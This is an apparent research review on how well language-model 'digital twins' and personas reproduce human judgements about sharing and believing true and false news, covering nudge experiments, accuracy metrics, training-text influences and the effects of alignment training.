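Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues found in 2021 that accuracy nudges made people more discerning about which political headlines they shared. Peng and colleagues repeated one of those experiments with 1,003 people and their digital twins, but used entertaining, non-political headlines. Eight were based on real stories, such as "Authorities Scramble To Find Stolen Solid Gold Toilet", and carried the name of a trusted outlet such as the BBC or *The Wall Street Journal*. The other eight were false, such as "Rare Pink Bananas Discovered, Touted as Nature's Cotton Candy", and carried the name of a less trusted source such as Reddit or the *National Enquirer*.

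Participants rated how likely they would be to share each headline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely). A control group started straight away. Another group first rated how funny an unrelated headline was, to show whether any warm-up task changed the answers. The other two groups received a nudge. One rated the accuracy of unrelated headlines, and the other said whether it was important to share only accurate and unbiased content.

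The published regression coefficients give these average ratings. (One coefficient has lost its minus sign in one of the paper's tables, but has it in two others.)

| Task before the headlines | People: false | People: true | People: discernment | Twins: false | Twins: true | Twins: discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.82 | 2.79 | −0.03 | 3.14 | 3.12 | −0.02 |
| Rate how funny a headline is | 2.95 | 2.78 | −0.17 | 3.35 | 3.39 | 0.04 |
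| Rate the accuracy of headlines | 2.78 | 2.80 | 0.02 | 2.79 | 3.39 | 0.60 |
| Say whether accuracy matters | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 2.62 | 3.04 | 0.42 |

Without a nudge, both people and twins were as willing to share false headlines as true ones. Rating accuracy beforehand improved people's discernment by only 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.25), and answering the question about importance improved it by 0.03 points (−0.17 to 0.23). The same nudges improved the twins' discernment by 0.61 points (0.41 to 0.82) and 0.44 points (0.24 to 0.64), respectively.

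The question about importance made people less willing to share both true and false headlines, by about 0.3 points each. If the study had used only false headlines, this nudge would have appeared to work. The same question lowered the twins' willingness to share false headlines by about half a point and hardly changed their willingness to share true ones.

The researchers also tested directly whether the effects differed between people and their twins, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other don't prove that the groups differ. The accuracy-rating task improved the twins' discernment by 0.57 points more than people's (0.28 to 0.85), and the question about importance improved it by 0.41 points more (0.12 to 0.69).

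They also repeated an analysis used by Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, which counts ratings above the middle of the scale as willingness to share and leaves out anyone who would never share such stories. The nudges increased the gap between true and false headlines by 14 and 12 percentage points in the twins, and by about one point each in people. Judging by the number of ratings, this analysis included about 600 people but only about 450 twins, so fewer twins said they would ever consider sharing news like this, even though the twins had given the headlines higher sharing ratings on average. People often chose the lowest rating, while the twins' ratings clustered around the middle of the scale.

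### Why the twins reacted

Peng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy entertaining stories enough to forget about accuracy, whereas digital twins don't feel that enjoyment and so put accuracy first by default. The control group doesn't fit this explanation well, because twins that received no nudge did not prefer true headlines.

The question about importance improved discernment only when it came first, so its position seems to have mattered. Every twin's prompt included the question, because participants in the other three groups answered it after rating the headlines. Perhaps an opening question about accuracy led GPT-4.1 to treat accuracy as the purpose of the survey. GPT-4.1 may also have learned the expected result from published research on nudges.

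Another of the 19 studies supports that last possibility. It tested the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known organ donation scenario, although the human participants in this study showed none. In a newer scenario about green energy, the humans showed the effect and the twins did not.

The twins sometimes reacted less strongly than people did. In a study where participants imagined situations such as a teammate missing a deadline, the details of the situation changed people's answers more than the twins'. But writing about a time they had felt grateful raised the twins' reported gratitude by 1.33 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.81 for people. A researcher therefore couldn't correct the twins' reactions by shrinking them all by the same amount.

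### How solid is the human result?

The lack of a clear effect on people does not contradict the earlier finding about political headlines. The researchers chose entertainment news because people might have other reasons for sharing it. A nudge towards accuracy can also help only people who have some idea which stories are false, and the researchers did not ask participants to judge this. The true stories were deliberately odd, such as one about a man who asked a judge to let him fight his ex-wife with swords, while a false one about dolphins detecting cancer could pass for ordinary science news. Participants did know which sources were more reliable, on average rating those of the true headlines 72% trustworthy and those of the false ones 28%. GPT-4.1 may also have had the advantage of seeing the true stories in its training text.

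The participants were also unusually experienced. They had already answered the 500 questions, which included 16 classic experiments on biases, and each took part in an average of seven or eight of the new studies. People who have seen many such tasks may pay little attention to a short warm-up question. But those who guessed its purpose might have tried to produce the result the researchers wanted, which would have made the nudge look more effective.

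The study also cannot rule out a small benefit. Among people who would consider sharing such stories, the confidence intervals allow for an improvement of five or six percentage points, which could matter on a platform with millions of users.

The human effect may have been small because the stories were entertaining or the participants were tired of surveys. But the twins' task was to answer as these particular people would about these headlines, so a good simulation would have shown a small effect too. Anyone who had tested the nudges only on the twins would have expected a large improvement that these people did not show.

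### What makes a post worth sharing?

The other experiment used conjoint analysis, a method from market research, to test how people weigh several features of a post. In this method, participants rate many combinations of features, and researchers work out how much each feature contributed to the ratings. Three hundred people and their twins rated 18 invented posts from 1 (very unlikely to share) to 7 (very likely to share). Each post combined one of four headlines with one of four sources (Reddit, Quora, the BBC or PBS), a liberal or conservative slant, entertaining or informative content, and 20, 200 or 2,000 likes. All four headlines were based on real stories, so the experiment measured how participants reacted to these features, not whether they could tell true news from false.

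For each participant, the researchers estimated how many points each option added to the rating. A feature's weight is the difference in points between that participant's most and least favoured options for it.

| Feature | Average weight: people | Average weight: twins |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| Source | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Number of likes | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Political slant | 0.33 | 0.70 |
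| Entertaining or informative content | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The headline had the largest effect on both groups' ratings, but its effect was much larger for people. Increasing the likes from 20 to 2,000 raised the twins' ratings by 0.98 points on average, compared with 0.12 for people, and 99% of the twins rated the more popular version higher. The twins also rated liberal posts 0.29 points higher than conservative ones, whereas people rated conservative posts 0.07 points higher.

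These weights probably understate the difference in reactions to likes. The gap between a feature's best and worst options can't be negative, so inconsistent answers create some apparent weight even for a feature the participant ignores. People probably answered less consistently than their twins, which would have raised people's weights more than the twins'.

Peng and colleagues conclude that people did not distinguish between more and less trustworthy sources, while the twins did. They base this on the share who preferred the trustworthy sources, 46% of people and 69% of twins. However, trustworthy sources had almost the same average advantage in both groups, 0.19 points for people and 0.20 for twins. So the twins mostly agreed with one another about sources, while people varied much more.

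The 46% also doesn't mean that most people preferred Reddit and Quora to the BBC and PBS, because the paper counts participants as preferring a source only if it raises their rating. Someone who would share nothing, and so gives every post a 1, has no preference but still lowers the percentage. Many people in the nudge experiment answered roughly this way.

The researchers also asked people and their twins to rate the importance of each feature on a seven-point scale. The twins rated likes least important, at 2.2, although likes had influenced their decisions more than anything except the headline. People rated likes 2.5, and likes had little influence on their decisions. The twins' ratings would therefore have misled anyone trying to find out what drove their choices.

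People's stated priorities also didn't fully match what influenced their ratings. They scored the source 5.2 for importance and the headline 5.5, but the headline influenced their ratings about three times as much as the source did. The twins scored the source 6.0 for importance. When asked whether shared news should be verifiably correct (1) or entertaining (6), the twins averaged 2.1 and people 2.8, so the twins leaned further towards correctness. The paper's text reverses this scale and reports the opposite.

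The prompt format may have contributed to the twins' strong reaction to likes. Putting all 18 posts in one prompt makes it easy to notice that the same few features vary from post to post, and a model might use each of them systematically. Simulating the experiment with one post shown at a time would test this explanation.

### Accurate but hardly individual

Across all 19 studies, Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as

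accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin and person ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, they differ by 1 out of a possible 6, so accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. To find out how much the 500 answers helped, the researchers also ran the model with less information and compared the results with random answers.

| What the prompt said about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
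|---|---|---|
| About 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The digital twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 reached by a model with no information about the person. The difference in accuracy between using the full profile and using only the 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The full profile did improve the correlation, but the average was still weak, at about 0.20.

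Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because most people's answers to a question are fairly close together. Suppose five people rate from 1 to 6 how willing they are to share a story, and two sets of twins try to reproduce the ratings.

| | Ratings | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | | |
| Twins that all give a typical answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.76 | None |
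| Twins in the right order but too high | 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

The first set is more accurate but can't be used to find the person most likely to share the story. The second set identifies that person but greatly overestimates how much the group would share.

Something similar happened in the real data from a study where participants rated how much they felt they lacked control over their lives. Replacing the demographic facts with the full profile raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but raised accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

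The twins' averages were typically off by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers calculate that asking about ten real people would give an average roughly as close to the truth. The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The 500 answers contain limited information about how people will answer unrelated questions, so the low correlations were not entirely due to GPT-4.1. The researchers trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the same profiles and up to 650 people's real answers to each new question. The average correlation of its predictions for the remaining people stayed below 0.29. Without any answers to the new questions, the twins matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, but only the accuracy of XGBoost trained on about 75.

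### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues name five ways in which the twins misrepresented people: insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological biases and hyper-rationality. Insufficient individuation means that the personal information changed the model's answers too little. In a study of attitudes to redistribution, for example, nearly all the twins reported that their fathers had only finished high school. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information (an average difference of 0.175) than to those of the real people (0.252). This comparison is a little harsh, since people would not exactly repeat their own answers either. The clustering of the twins' sharing ratings around the middle of the scale is a clear case of the same problem. It hides both the people who share nothing and those who share a great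 deal.

The full twins' answers were even closer, at 0.132, to those of twins built from demographic facts alone, which is evidence of stereotyping. The twins also exaggerated liberal participants' support for regulating fees and surcharges. In a simulation of partisan headlines, this stereotyping could make each side look more uniform than it is.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. This representation bias matters for misinformation research because many false claims are aimed at people with strong political views.

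The twins showed several ideological biases. They were more likely than people to think that others can be trusted, objected less to employers using algorithms to choose staff, and preferred liberal posts in the sharing experiment. That last preference suggests that they would also misjudge politically slanted headlines. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory that worked on the dataset and the mega-study, reports that richer descriptions of people led to more progressive answers. If so, adding detail to a persona prompt could make this error worse.

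A hyper-rational twin knows more and reasons better than the person it simulates. The twins had nearly perfect knowledge of marketplace fees and knew more than people did about how recommendation algorithms work. This distortion seems the most directly relevant to misinformation, because a twin could recognise a false claim that its human counterpart would believe. The two experiments don't show whether this happens, because nobody had to judge whether the headlines in the sharing tasks were true.

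Misinformation may also be a harder topic than most. Across the 164 outcomes, correlations between twins and people tended to be lower for political questions and for those with a socially desirable answer. The researchers classified most of the outcomes in both sharing experiments as having a socially desirable answer. But correlations were higher than usual for questions about social topics or thinking skills, and many of the same outcomes also fall into those categories.

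### Would another model or another kind of twin do better?

The researchers repeated the simulations with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. None performed significantly better overall than GPT-4.1. Lowering GPT-4.1's temperature from 0.7 to 0 helped slightly, raising the average correlation to 0.23 and accuracy to 0.752. Shortening each profile to a summary of about 13,000 characters made little difference, so most of the detail in the full profiles was apparently redundant.

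They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on the answers in Twin-2K-500. The fine-tuned version did not significantly outperform the ordinary one either, and it was worse at following instructions about how to format its answers. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, was more accurate than the original Llama but less accurate than GPT-4.1.

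These tests make it unlikely that the poor results came from an unlucky choice of model in 2025. They are weaker evidence about the misinformation experiments in particular, because the paper reports the comparisons only pooled across all outcomes. GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro could match GPT-4.1's average performance and still react differently to an accuracy nudge.

Twins based on questionnaires also don't represent every kind of twin. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported much better results. These twins predicted people's answers to a general social survey 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers. Peng and colleagues could not check this result because the data are not public, and they note that some of the interviews may have overlapped with the test questions.

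The two teams also calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues compared each person's answers with their twin's across many questions. A twin can do well on this measure just by agreeing with the statements that most people agree with. The Columbia team correlated the answers of people and their twins across participants, one question at a time, which is what a researcher needs to find out who is likely to share a false story.

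It is hard to predict where twins will go wrong. The Columbia team asked 68 people, mostly academics, managers and students, to predict the results of five of the studies, none of them about misinformation. Within its margin of error, the group's average prediction matched the effect on people in all five studies, but matched the effect on the twins in only two.

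## How does training text shape simulated misinformation judgements?

Pretraining probably explains part of why simulated judgements differ from real people's. The text a model learns from contains popular falsehoods, the fact-checks that correct them, and research on who believes them. It contains much less about other influences on people's answers, such as boredom or a conversation with a friend. The falsehoods, the fact-checks, the research and the gaps would each distort a simulation differently, and correcting for one might not correct for the others.

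### Popular falsehoods

A model trained to predict text will pick up common misconceptions along with facts. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested for this with 817 questions that some people get wrong. A human participant gave true answers to 94% of them and false but informative answers to 6%, while the best model gave false but informative answers to 42%.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. The largest version of GPT-Neo/J was 17% less truthful than a version one-sixtieth its size, apparently because larger models imitate their training text more closely, including its mistakes. Small models also give vaguer answers, which are rarely false, but the larger models did worse on a multiple-choice version too, where models could not give vague answers. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the model Gopher, points out that the question writers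 had looked for questions GPT-3 got wrong, so GPT-3's own score was bound to be low. But larger models also did worse in other families, such as GPT-2 and T5.

More recent models can usually distinguish false claims from true ones, at least when they aren't asked to play a role. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini rated the credibility of 490 fact-checked false claims and 466 credible news items on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, the models rated the news items 2.1 to 2.4 points higher than the false claims.

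*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models that have only been pretrained still reproduce many typical human mistakes, though usually less often than people do. Falsehoods in the training text can therefore explain why a simulated person believes a widespread myth, but not why simulated people so often know more than the people they represent.

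### Fact-checks and old headlines

Many studies use false claims that a fact-checking site debunked years earlier, so the model may have read the verdict in its training text. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o judged 70% of claims from before 2024 correctly, but only 49% of claims from 2025, which came after its training text ended. Exposure to verdicts could explain some of this gap, but the newer claims may also have been harder.

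Models can do well without having read a fact-checker's verdict. Kanaan and colleagues used only claims from September 2024 or later, after the three models were released. Removing quotations, attributions and the names of American politicians hardly changed the results. The models could have relied on how plausible each item was, or on differences in style between news reports and the claims that fact-checkers collect.

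To find out how much stored knowledge affects a simulation, researchers need claims that the model's training text can't have covered. Such claims are hard to find. A model may be wrong about when its training text ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that Grok-4 gives a date of November 2023, although its knowledge of dated events runs to late 2024. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) notes that a new claim may concern an old event that the training text already covers. Asking a language model to write new misinformation doesn't guarantee that the result is false, either. Kanaan and colleagues checked 150 stories that models had been asked to make misleading, and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false.

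Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They asked GPT-4o-mini about 20 events from after its cutoff of October 2023 and kept the eight its answers showed no knowledge of, including the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. They then used GPT-4o to write 240 false claims about these events and added 40 true ones. The false claims had never circulated, so no training text could contain a fact-check of them. In the role of 50 people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, GPT-4o-mini rated how believable all 280 claims were, from 1 to 7.

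The simulated people rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones. In a separate request without a persona, GPT-4o-mini responded that it had no reliable basis for judging 108 of the false claims. The gap was only 0.28 points on these, compared with 1.27 points on the 122 claims for which its response cited general knowledge of the topic, such as knowing that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips. Knowledge seems to account for much of the simulated people's discernment. Absurdity may also explain some of the difference, because a claim about microchips is more absurd than most, and people who know nothing about the Forum would probably doubt it too.

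In July 2026, 749 Americans each rated 20 of the same claims. The personas were not based on these people, so only the averages are comparable. Some participants and all the personas also rated claims after a briefing on 13 persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear. The briefing included a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false.

| | GPT-4o-mini personas | People |
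|---|---|---|
| Average rating of true claims, no briefing | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Chance of rating a true claim above a false one, no briefing | 68% | 76% |
| Gain in discernment from the briefing, all claims | 1.29 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Gain on claims they knew little about | 1.38 | 0.42 |

Without the briefing, people did better than the personas, which is the reverse of the usual problem. The people had lived through the events about two years earlier, but the model's training text did not cover them. A fair test with recent claims needs participants who have had as little exposure to the events as the model.

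The briefing helped the personas far more than it helped people, and it helped them most on the claims they had no basis for judging. Stored facts about the claims therefore can't explain why the briefing had a larger effect on the personas. GPT-4o-mini may follow a briefing more closely than people do. It also had to name the strategies in each claim before rating it, which the participants did not have to do.

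### Pretending not to know

Researchers who use older claims rely on the model to answer without drawing on what its training text said about them. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) show that this often fails. They built digital twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset and tested them on 16 well-known effects from research on biases in judgement. DeepSeek V4-Flash, the most successful of six models, reproduced 11 of the human results, and Gemma-4-31B reproduced 5.

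In one of these experiments, people see an arbitrary number before estimating how many countries there are in Africa, and their estimates shift towards that number. The number had almost no effect on the twins, which often gave the correct answer, 54. Qwen 2.5 Max did so 99.95% of the time. Another experiment tests omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting. About 45% of people refuse a vaccine in this scenario, whereas five of the models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Anyone simulating vaccine rumours with such twins would start with a population that shows little vaccine hesitancy, though alignment training may be partly responsible.

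Peng and colleagues found something similar with choices between products. Adding an option can change which of the original ones people prefer, but it did not shift their twins' preferences in this way.

Demographic personas may make no difference to what a model treats as true. In *Persuasion at Play* (2025), Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B judged at least 98% of one set of rumours correctly, whether they played someone old or young, male or female, rural or urban. The study's human participants were familiar with the news items only about 5% of the time. With the same personas, the models judged only 41% to 51% of a second set correctly, so their knowledge was incomplete, but the persona again made little difference.

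Telling a model the date of the survey, as Choi and colleagues did in their prompts, is unlikely to solve the problem. Zhang and Ma tested this on answers from a survey that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic. Changing the date or the news events in the prompt barely changed how accurately most of the models predicted those answers, although the models usually recognised the date when asked about it.

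A more explicit instruction says that the person has never heard of something. Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, 2026) tested this by pairing obscure but real products, chemicals and organisations with invented names of the same type. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a food supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". They told five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families to play someone who had never heard of either item. When they asked two of the models directly, neither ever claimed to know the real item. But all five models rated real items with a good record higher than their invented partners, by an average of 0.32 points on a seven-point scale.

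The models rated real items with a bad record lower than invented ones on one question and higher on another. When asked how safe a household chemical was, they rated real, hazardous chemicals 0.57 points lower than invented ones. When asked whether they would buy from a company, they rated real companies with a bad record 0.63 points higher than invented ones. Perhaps answers to a direct question draw on what the model learned about an item in training, while answers to an indirect one mostly favor familiar names. If false news works the same way, a fact-check learned in training would lower a claim's accuracy rating but might not make the simulated person less willing to share it.

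Lee and colleagues did not test any people, and someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb, which looks like a misprint. But their design would suit misinformation research. A researcher could pair each debunked headline with a newly written one of the same kind, tell simulated people that both are new to them, and compare the difference between the two ratings with the difference among real people who have seen neither headline.

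Some models hold back information more easily when it appears in the prompt. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote scenes such as one in which a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish where a mirror is hidden, and a companion then asks what they said. Characters played by 11 open-weight models revealed such secrets about two-thirds of the time, after an adjustment for lucky guesses, even though most of the models could state correctly that the character had not understood.

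Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely made this mistake, but their success depended partly on the prompt format. With a different format, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from never revealing speech the character could not hear to revealing it 21% of the time. Researchers can prevent the problem by deleting the secret from the prompt, but they cannot simply delete a fact-check that a model learned during training.

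### Published research on who is gullible

Training text also includes misinformation research, so a simulation may repeat a published finding instead of predicting what its participants would do. Peng and colleagues suspect this happened when their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic scenario but none in a new one. Repetition of published findings could also explain why accuracy nudges worked on the twins.

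An effect's presence in the training text does not guarantee that a model will reproduce it. The biases that Zhang and Ma tested are textbook material, yet five of their six models reproduced fewer than half of the human results. In Guo and colleagues' study, asking GPT-4o-mini personas about accuracy beforehand had no effect on their discernment. This doesn't contradict the result with the twins, because the well-known finding about accuracy nudges concerns what people share, and Guo and colleagues asked about belief.

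Choi and colleagues looked for signs of this influence in the models' reasoning and in training text. They collected 42,583 chains of reasoning, the text in which a model works towards its answer. Three language models then listed the traits each chain relied on, and the researchers counted only the traits that all three named. Political leaning and trust in science came up most often. Social media use and health literacy were also common, and facts about the person's friends were rarer.

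They then searched the open training corpus of the Olmo models and found 187 passages that mention one of the traits together with misinformation or disinformation. Three language models classified the direction of each link, so a passage saying that people who trust science believe fewer rumours, for instance, would count as negative. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy often appeared alongside misinformation, and the passages tended to link each trait to misinformation in one direction.

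This fits the simulated answers, in which the models gave too much weight to some of the same traits. But as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the text caused the answers. The corpus is Olmo's training data, and nobody outside the companies can search the training data for GPT-5.1 or Grok. A model's chain of reasoning is also not a reliable record of what determined its answer. And political leaning and trust in science do help predict what people believe, so even a model that weighted them perfectly would mention them often.

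The method also makes personal networks look rarer than they are. The list of traits split networks into 13 items, such as the age, gender and politics of a person's contacts, but had a single item for the person's own politics, so mentions of friends were spread over many small counts. Many of the phrases used to search the training corpus were sociological jargon, such as "political leaning of alters" (alters are the people someone knows), and would not match a blog post about a brother-in-law who keeps forwarding rumours.

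Researchers could test whether training text causes changes in simulated judgements by training a model on invented studies reporting that left-handed people believe more rumours. If the model then simulated left-handed people as more credulous, it would have learned this link from the text, because nothing suggests that the link exists in real people.

### What people rarely write down

A stated attitude is easy for a model to use. If a profile describes a woman as trusting scientists a lot, the model needs only one familiar association to predict that she will doubt the copper bracelet. Using her network takes several steps. A profile from the health survey might list three contacts, show that she discusses health with only one of them, and give his age, education and politics. It doesn't include her contacts' beliefs, so the model has to identify the right contact, infer what he thinks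 of copper bracelets, and then estimate how much his opinion matters to her.

Choi and colleagues suggest that models may need a different design, one that represents relationships directly. Training text may be another obstacle. In their results, the models gave little weight to a summary of the friends' average politics, even though it was as easy to read as the participant's own politics. The training text may contain very little about how friends' views affect what someone believes, compared with how much it contains about conservatives or people who distrust science.

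Sharing also depends on things a profile leaves out. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that people share stories to express who they are, to entertain, or to signal something to others. Training text describes these motives in general, but no survey records that a participant was bored that evening or always forwards what her uncle sends. Without such details, simulated answers will vary too little and follow the recorded traits too closely.

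But missing details can't be the whole explanation. In the two American surveys, a regression given the same profiles predicted sharing much better than the language models did. The profiles therefore contained useful information about who shares, which the language models did not use well.

When a profile omits a detail, a model may fill it in with whatever usually accompanies the details given. Zhang and Ma give the example of a 65-year-old persona, for whom a model may make assumptions about retirement, health and income that the researcher never specified. This makes simulated people with similar profiles more alike than real people with those profiles are.

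Zhang and Ma also found some evidence that models' associations are narrower than people's. They compared the words that people and three models associate with terms from psychology, such as personality traits. People gave fewer responses in total but used a wider range of words, and the human and model networks shared fewer than half of their words. Some of this difference is expected because the human answers came from many individuals. The models, which included Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also small or fairly old.

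### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation fits some of the mismatches between simulated and real people and fails to fit others.

| Feature of the training text | Mismatches it could explain | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Popular falsehoods | Simulated people who believe a widespread myth more than real people do | Errors about claims too new to have spread |
| Fact-checks and other correct answers | Twins that know too much; GPT-4's lower ratings for old false claims than for week-old ones | The personas' strong reaction to a briefing about claims the model knew nothing about |
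| Research on misinformation | Too much weight on politics and trust in science; perhaps the twins' response to accuracy nudges | Textbook biases that most models failed to show |
| Little about everyday influences | Ignored friends and family; poor prediction of sharing; too little variety | Twins that know too much |

The most direct way to isolate the effect of training text is to change only that text. Researchers could invent a false claim, take an open-weight model, and train copies of it on different additional texts of the same length. Each copy would then simulate the same people.

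| Additional text | Expected change if the explanation is right |
|---|---|
| Posts that repeat the claim as true | Simulated people believe it more, whatever their profile |
| Fact-checks of the claim | They believe it less, even if the profile says they have never heard of it |
| Invented studies about left-handed people | Left-handed simulated people believe it more |
| Everyday messages in which friends change each other's minds | Answers depend more on the friends in the profile |
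| Unrelated text | No change |

A few thousand documents added at the end of training may affect a model more than the same documents would if they were mixed in among trillions of words, so the experiment would show what effects each kind of text can have, but not how much it has shaped existing models. Researchers would also need to test both the pretrained and chat versions of the model, because alignment training could hide or strengthen these effects.

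## How does alignment training shape simulated misinformation judgements?

Alignment training rewards a model for truthful, harmless and agreeable answers, which may make it worse at simulating people who believe false claims. Comparisons of the same models before and after this training show that it changes simulated opinions a great deal, though not always for the worse. None of these comparisons had simulated and real people rate the same true and false news claims, so any conclusion about misinformation is partly an inference.

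### How a reward could change a believer's answer

Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* that alignment training includes examples of offensive or unsafe requests paired with refusals. Developers also ask people to compare several of a model's replies to the same request, then train it to give more of the kind people prefer.

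Suppose a researcher asks the resulting model to play the woman in Ohio, who would rate the celery juice claim 3 out of 4 for accuracy. Alignment training could affect the model's answer in several ways.

| What the training rewards | What might happen to her answer |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | The model gives no rating |
| Stating only what is true | She rates the claim 2 |
| Correcting mistakes | She rates it 3, and a note adds that celery juice is not a treatment |
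| Sounding considerate and responsible | She says she would ask her doctor before sharing it |
| Giving the one best reply | Everyone with a similar profile gives the same rating |

A single reward can reduce both belief and variety. For the most common way of training on preferences, theory gives the ideal result as

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Suppose that 40% of a simulated group originally call a claim accurate, and that the reward multiplies the odds of "inaccurate" by six. The odds of "accurate" go from 40:60 to 40:360, so only 10% of the group now believe the claim. If "accurate" counts as 1 and "inaccurate" as 0, the standard deviation of the answers falls from 0.49 to 0.30.

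This happens only if the preference carries over into role play. People judging ordinary conversations would prefer a reply that calls the claim false, but those judging a role play might prefer one that suits the character. The same formula would then make the simulation more faithful.

### The same models before and after training

Lyman and colleagues tested six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families, each with and without alignment training. The prompts were unfinished first-person statements, such as one in which an atheist who dislikes Christians is about to give an opinion of them. GPT-4o classified the 5,400 answers.

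The original models refused about 2% of the time, and the aligned ones up to ten times as often. With the same prompt, about 1% of the original models' answers contained moral commentary, compared with about 40% of the aligned models'. The aligned models also often answered as an AI assistant, and did so in almost a quarter of their answers even when the prompt forbade it.

Even with that instruction, the aligned models softened the characters' opinions. A third of the prompts described a dislike. About a third of the original models' answers were negative, compared with only about 9% of the aligned models' answers. The aligned models' answers also matched the stated attitude less often, about 60% of the time instead of nearly 80%. These differences were largest when the character disliked a group, and much smaller when the question was about cargo shorts. Aligned models were unusually reluctant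 even to give an opinion of people whose favourite colour was orange, green or purple. Alignment training made almost no difference to whether characters described as Republicans, Democrats or independents gave an opinion or stuck to it.

In a second experiment, the models simulated 1,322 Americans who had listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. The models almost never refused. The original models were more negative than people, but alignment training made them less negative than people and made their words less extreme than people's. People used harsher words for Republicans than for Democrats, and alignment training greatly reduced this difference in the models' words. But the aligned models followed the instructions more reliably and were closer to people in how often they mentioned social groups. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model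 is always better for simulating people.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer loss of realism. Eleven open models, used without personas, judged the same descriptions of fictional people that human participants had judged. In one of the four surveys, about 500 people in Germany imagined being landlords and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. The table shows how three characteristics changed the rating on a five-point scale.

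| Applicant | People | Llama-3.1-70B before alignment training | Llama-3.1-70B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans woman, compared with a man who is not trans | −0.21 | −0.18 | +0.05 |
| Trans man, compared with a man who is not trans | −0.20 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| Gay, compared with straight | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.00 |

Before alignment training, Llama reproduced the human prejudices almost exactly, but the aligned version did not show them. Other models did not follow this pattern. Mistral-7B, for example, favoured trans women both before and after alignment training. The unaligned models also gave many unusable answers, so their results are based on less data.

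The aligned models still showed stereotypes on two other tests, which mention social groups less directly. Weeber and colleagues therefore suspect that words such as "trans" trigger a socially approved response learned in training, although they did not check this by examining the models' internal workings. A false story about migrants could trigger a similar response, and simulated people would then reject it because of its subject, whether or not the people they represent would find it credible.

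*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well models with and without alignment training predicted people's decisions in games. One game resembles judging information from a doubtful source. Over 20 rounds, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, whatever the product's quality. The model without alignment training predicted decisions better in 32 of 36 comparisons for this game, and in 213 of 235 across four kinds of multi-round game. In two of the other kinds, instructing the models to predict what a human would do did not remove the advantage.

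Aligned models were better at predicting how people play one-round games and choose between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment training shifts predictions towards how people ought to behave. This shift works for simple decisions, but less well in repeated games, where players have reasons to trust or punish each other. Rating a single headline is more like a one-round game, while deciding whether to believe an outlet that has been wrong before is more like a repeated one.

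### When people disagree

Alignment training may improve or worsen simulations, depending on how much people disagree. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 13 pairs of models on 20 sets of human data, ranging from opinion polls to moral dilemmas. They scored how well each model predicted the distribution of answers, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every option equal probability. Alignment training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and became a loss on the most divisive questions.

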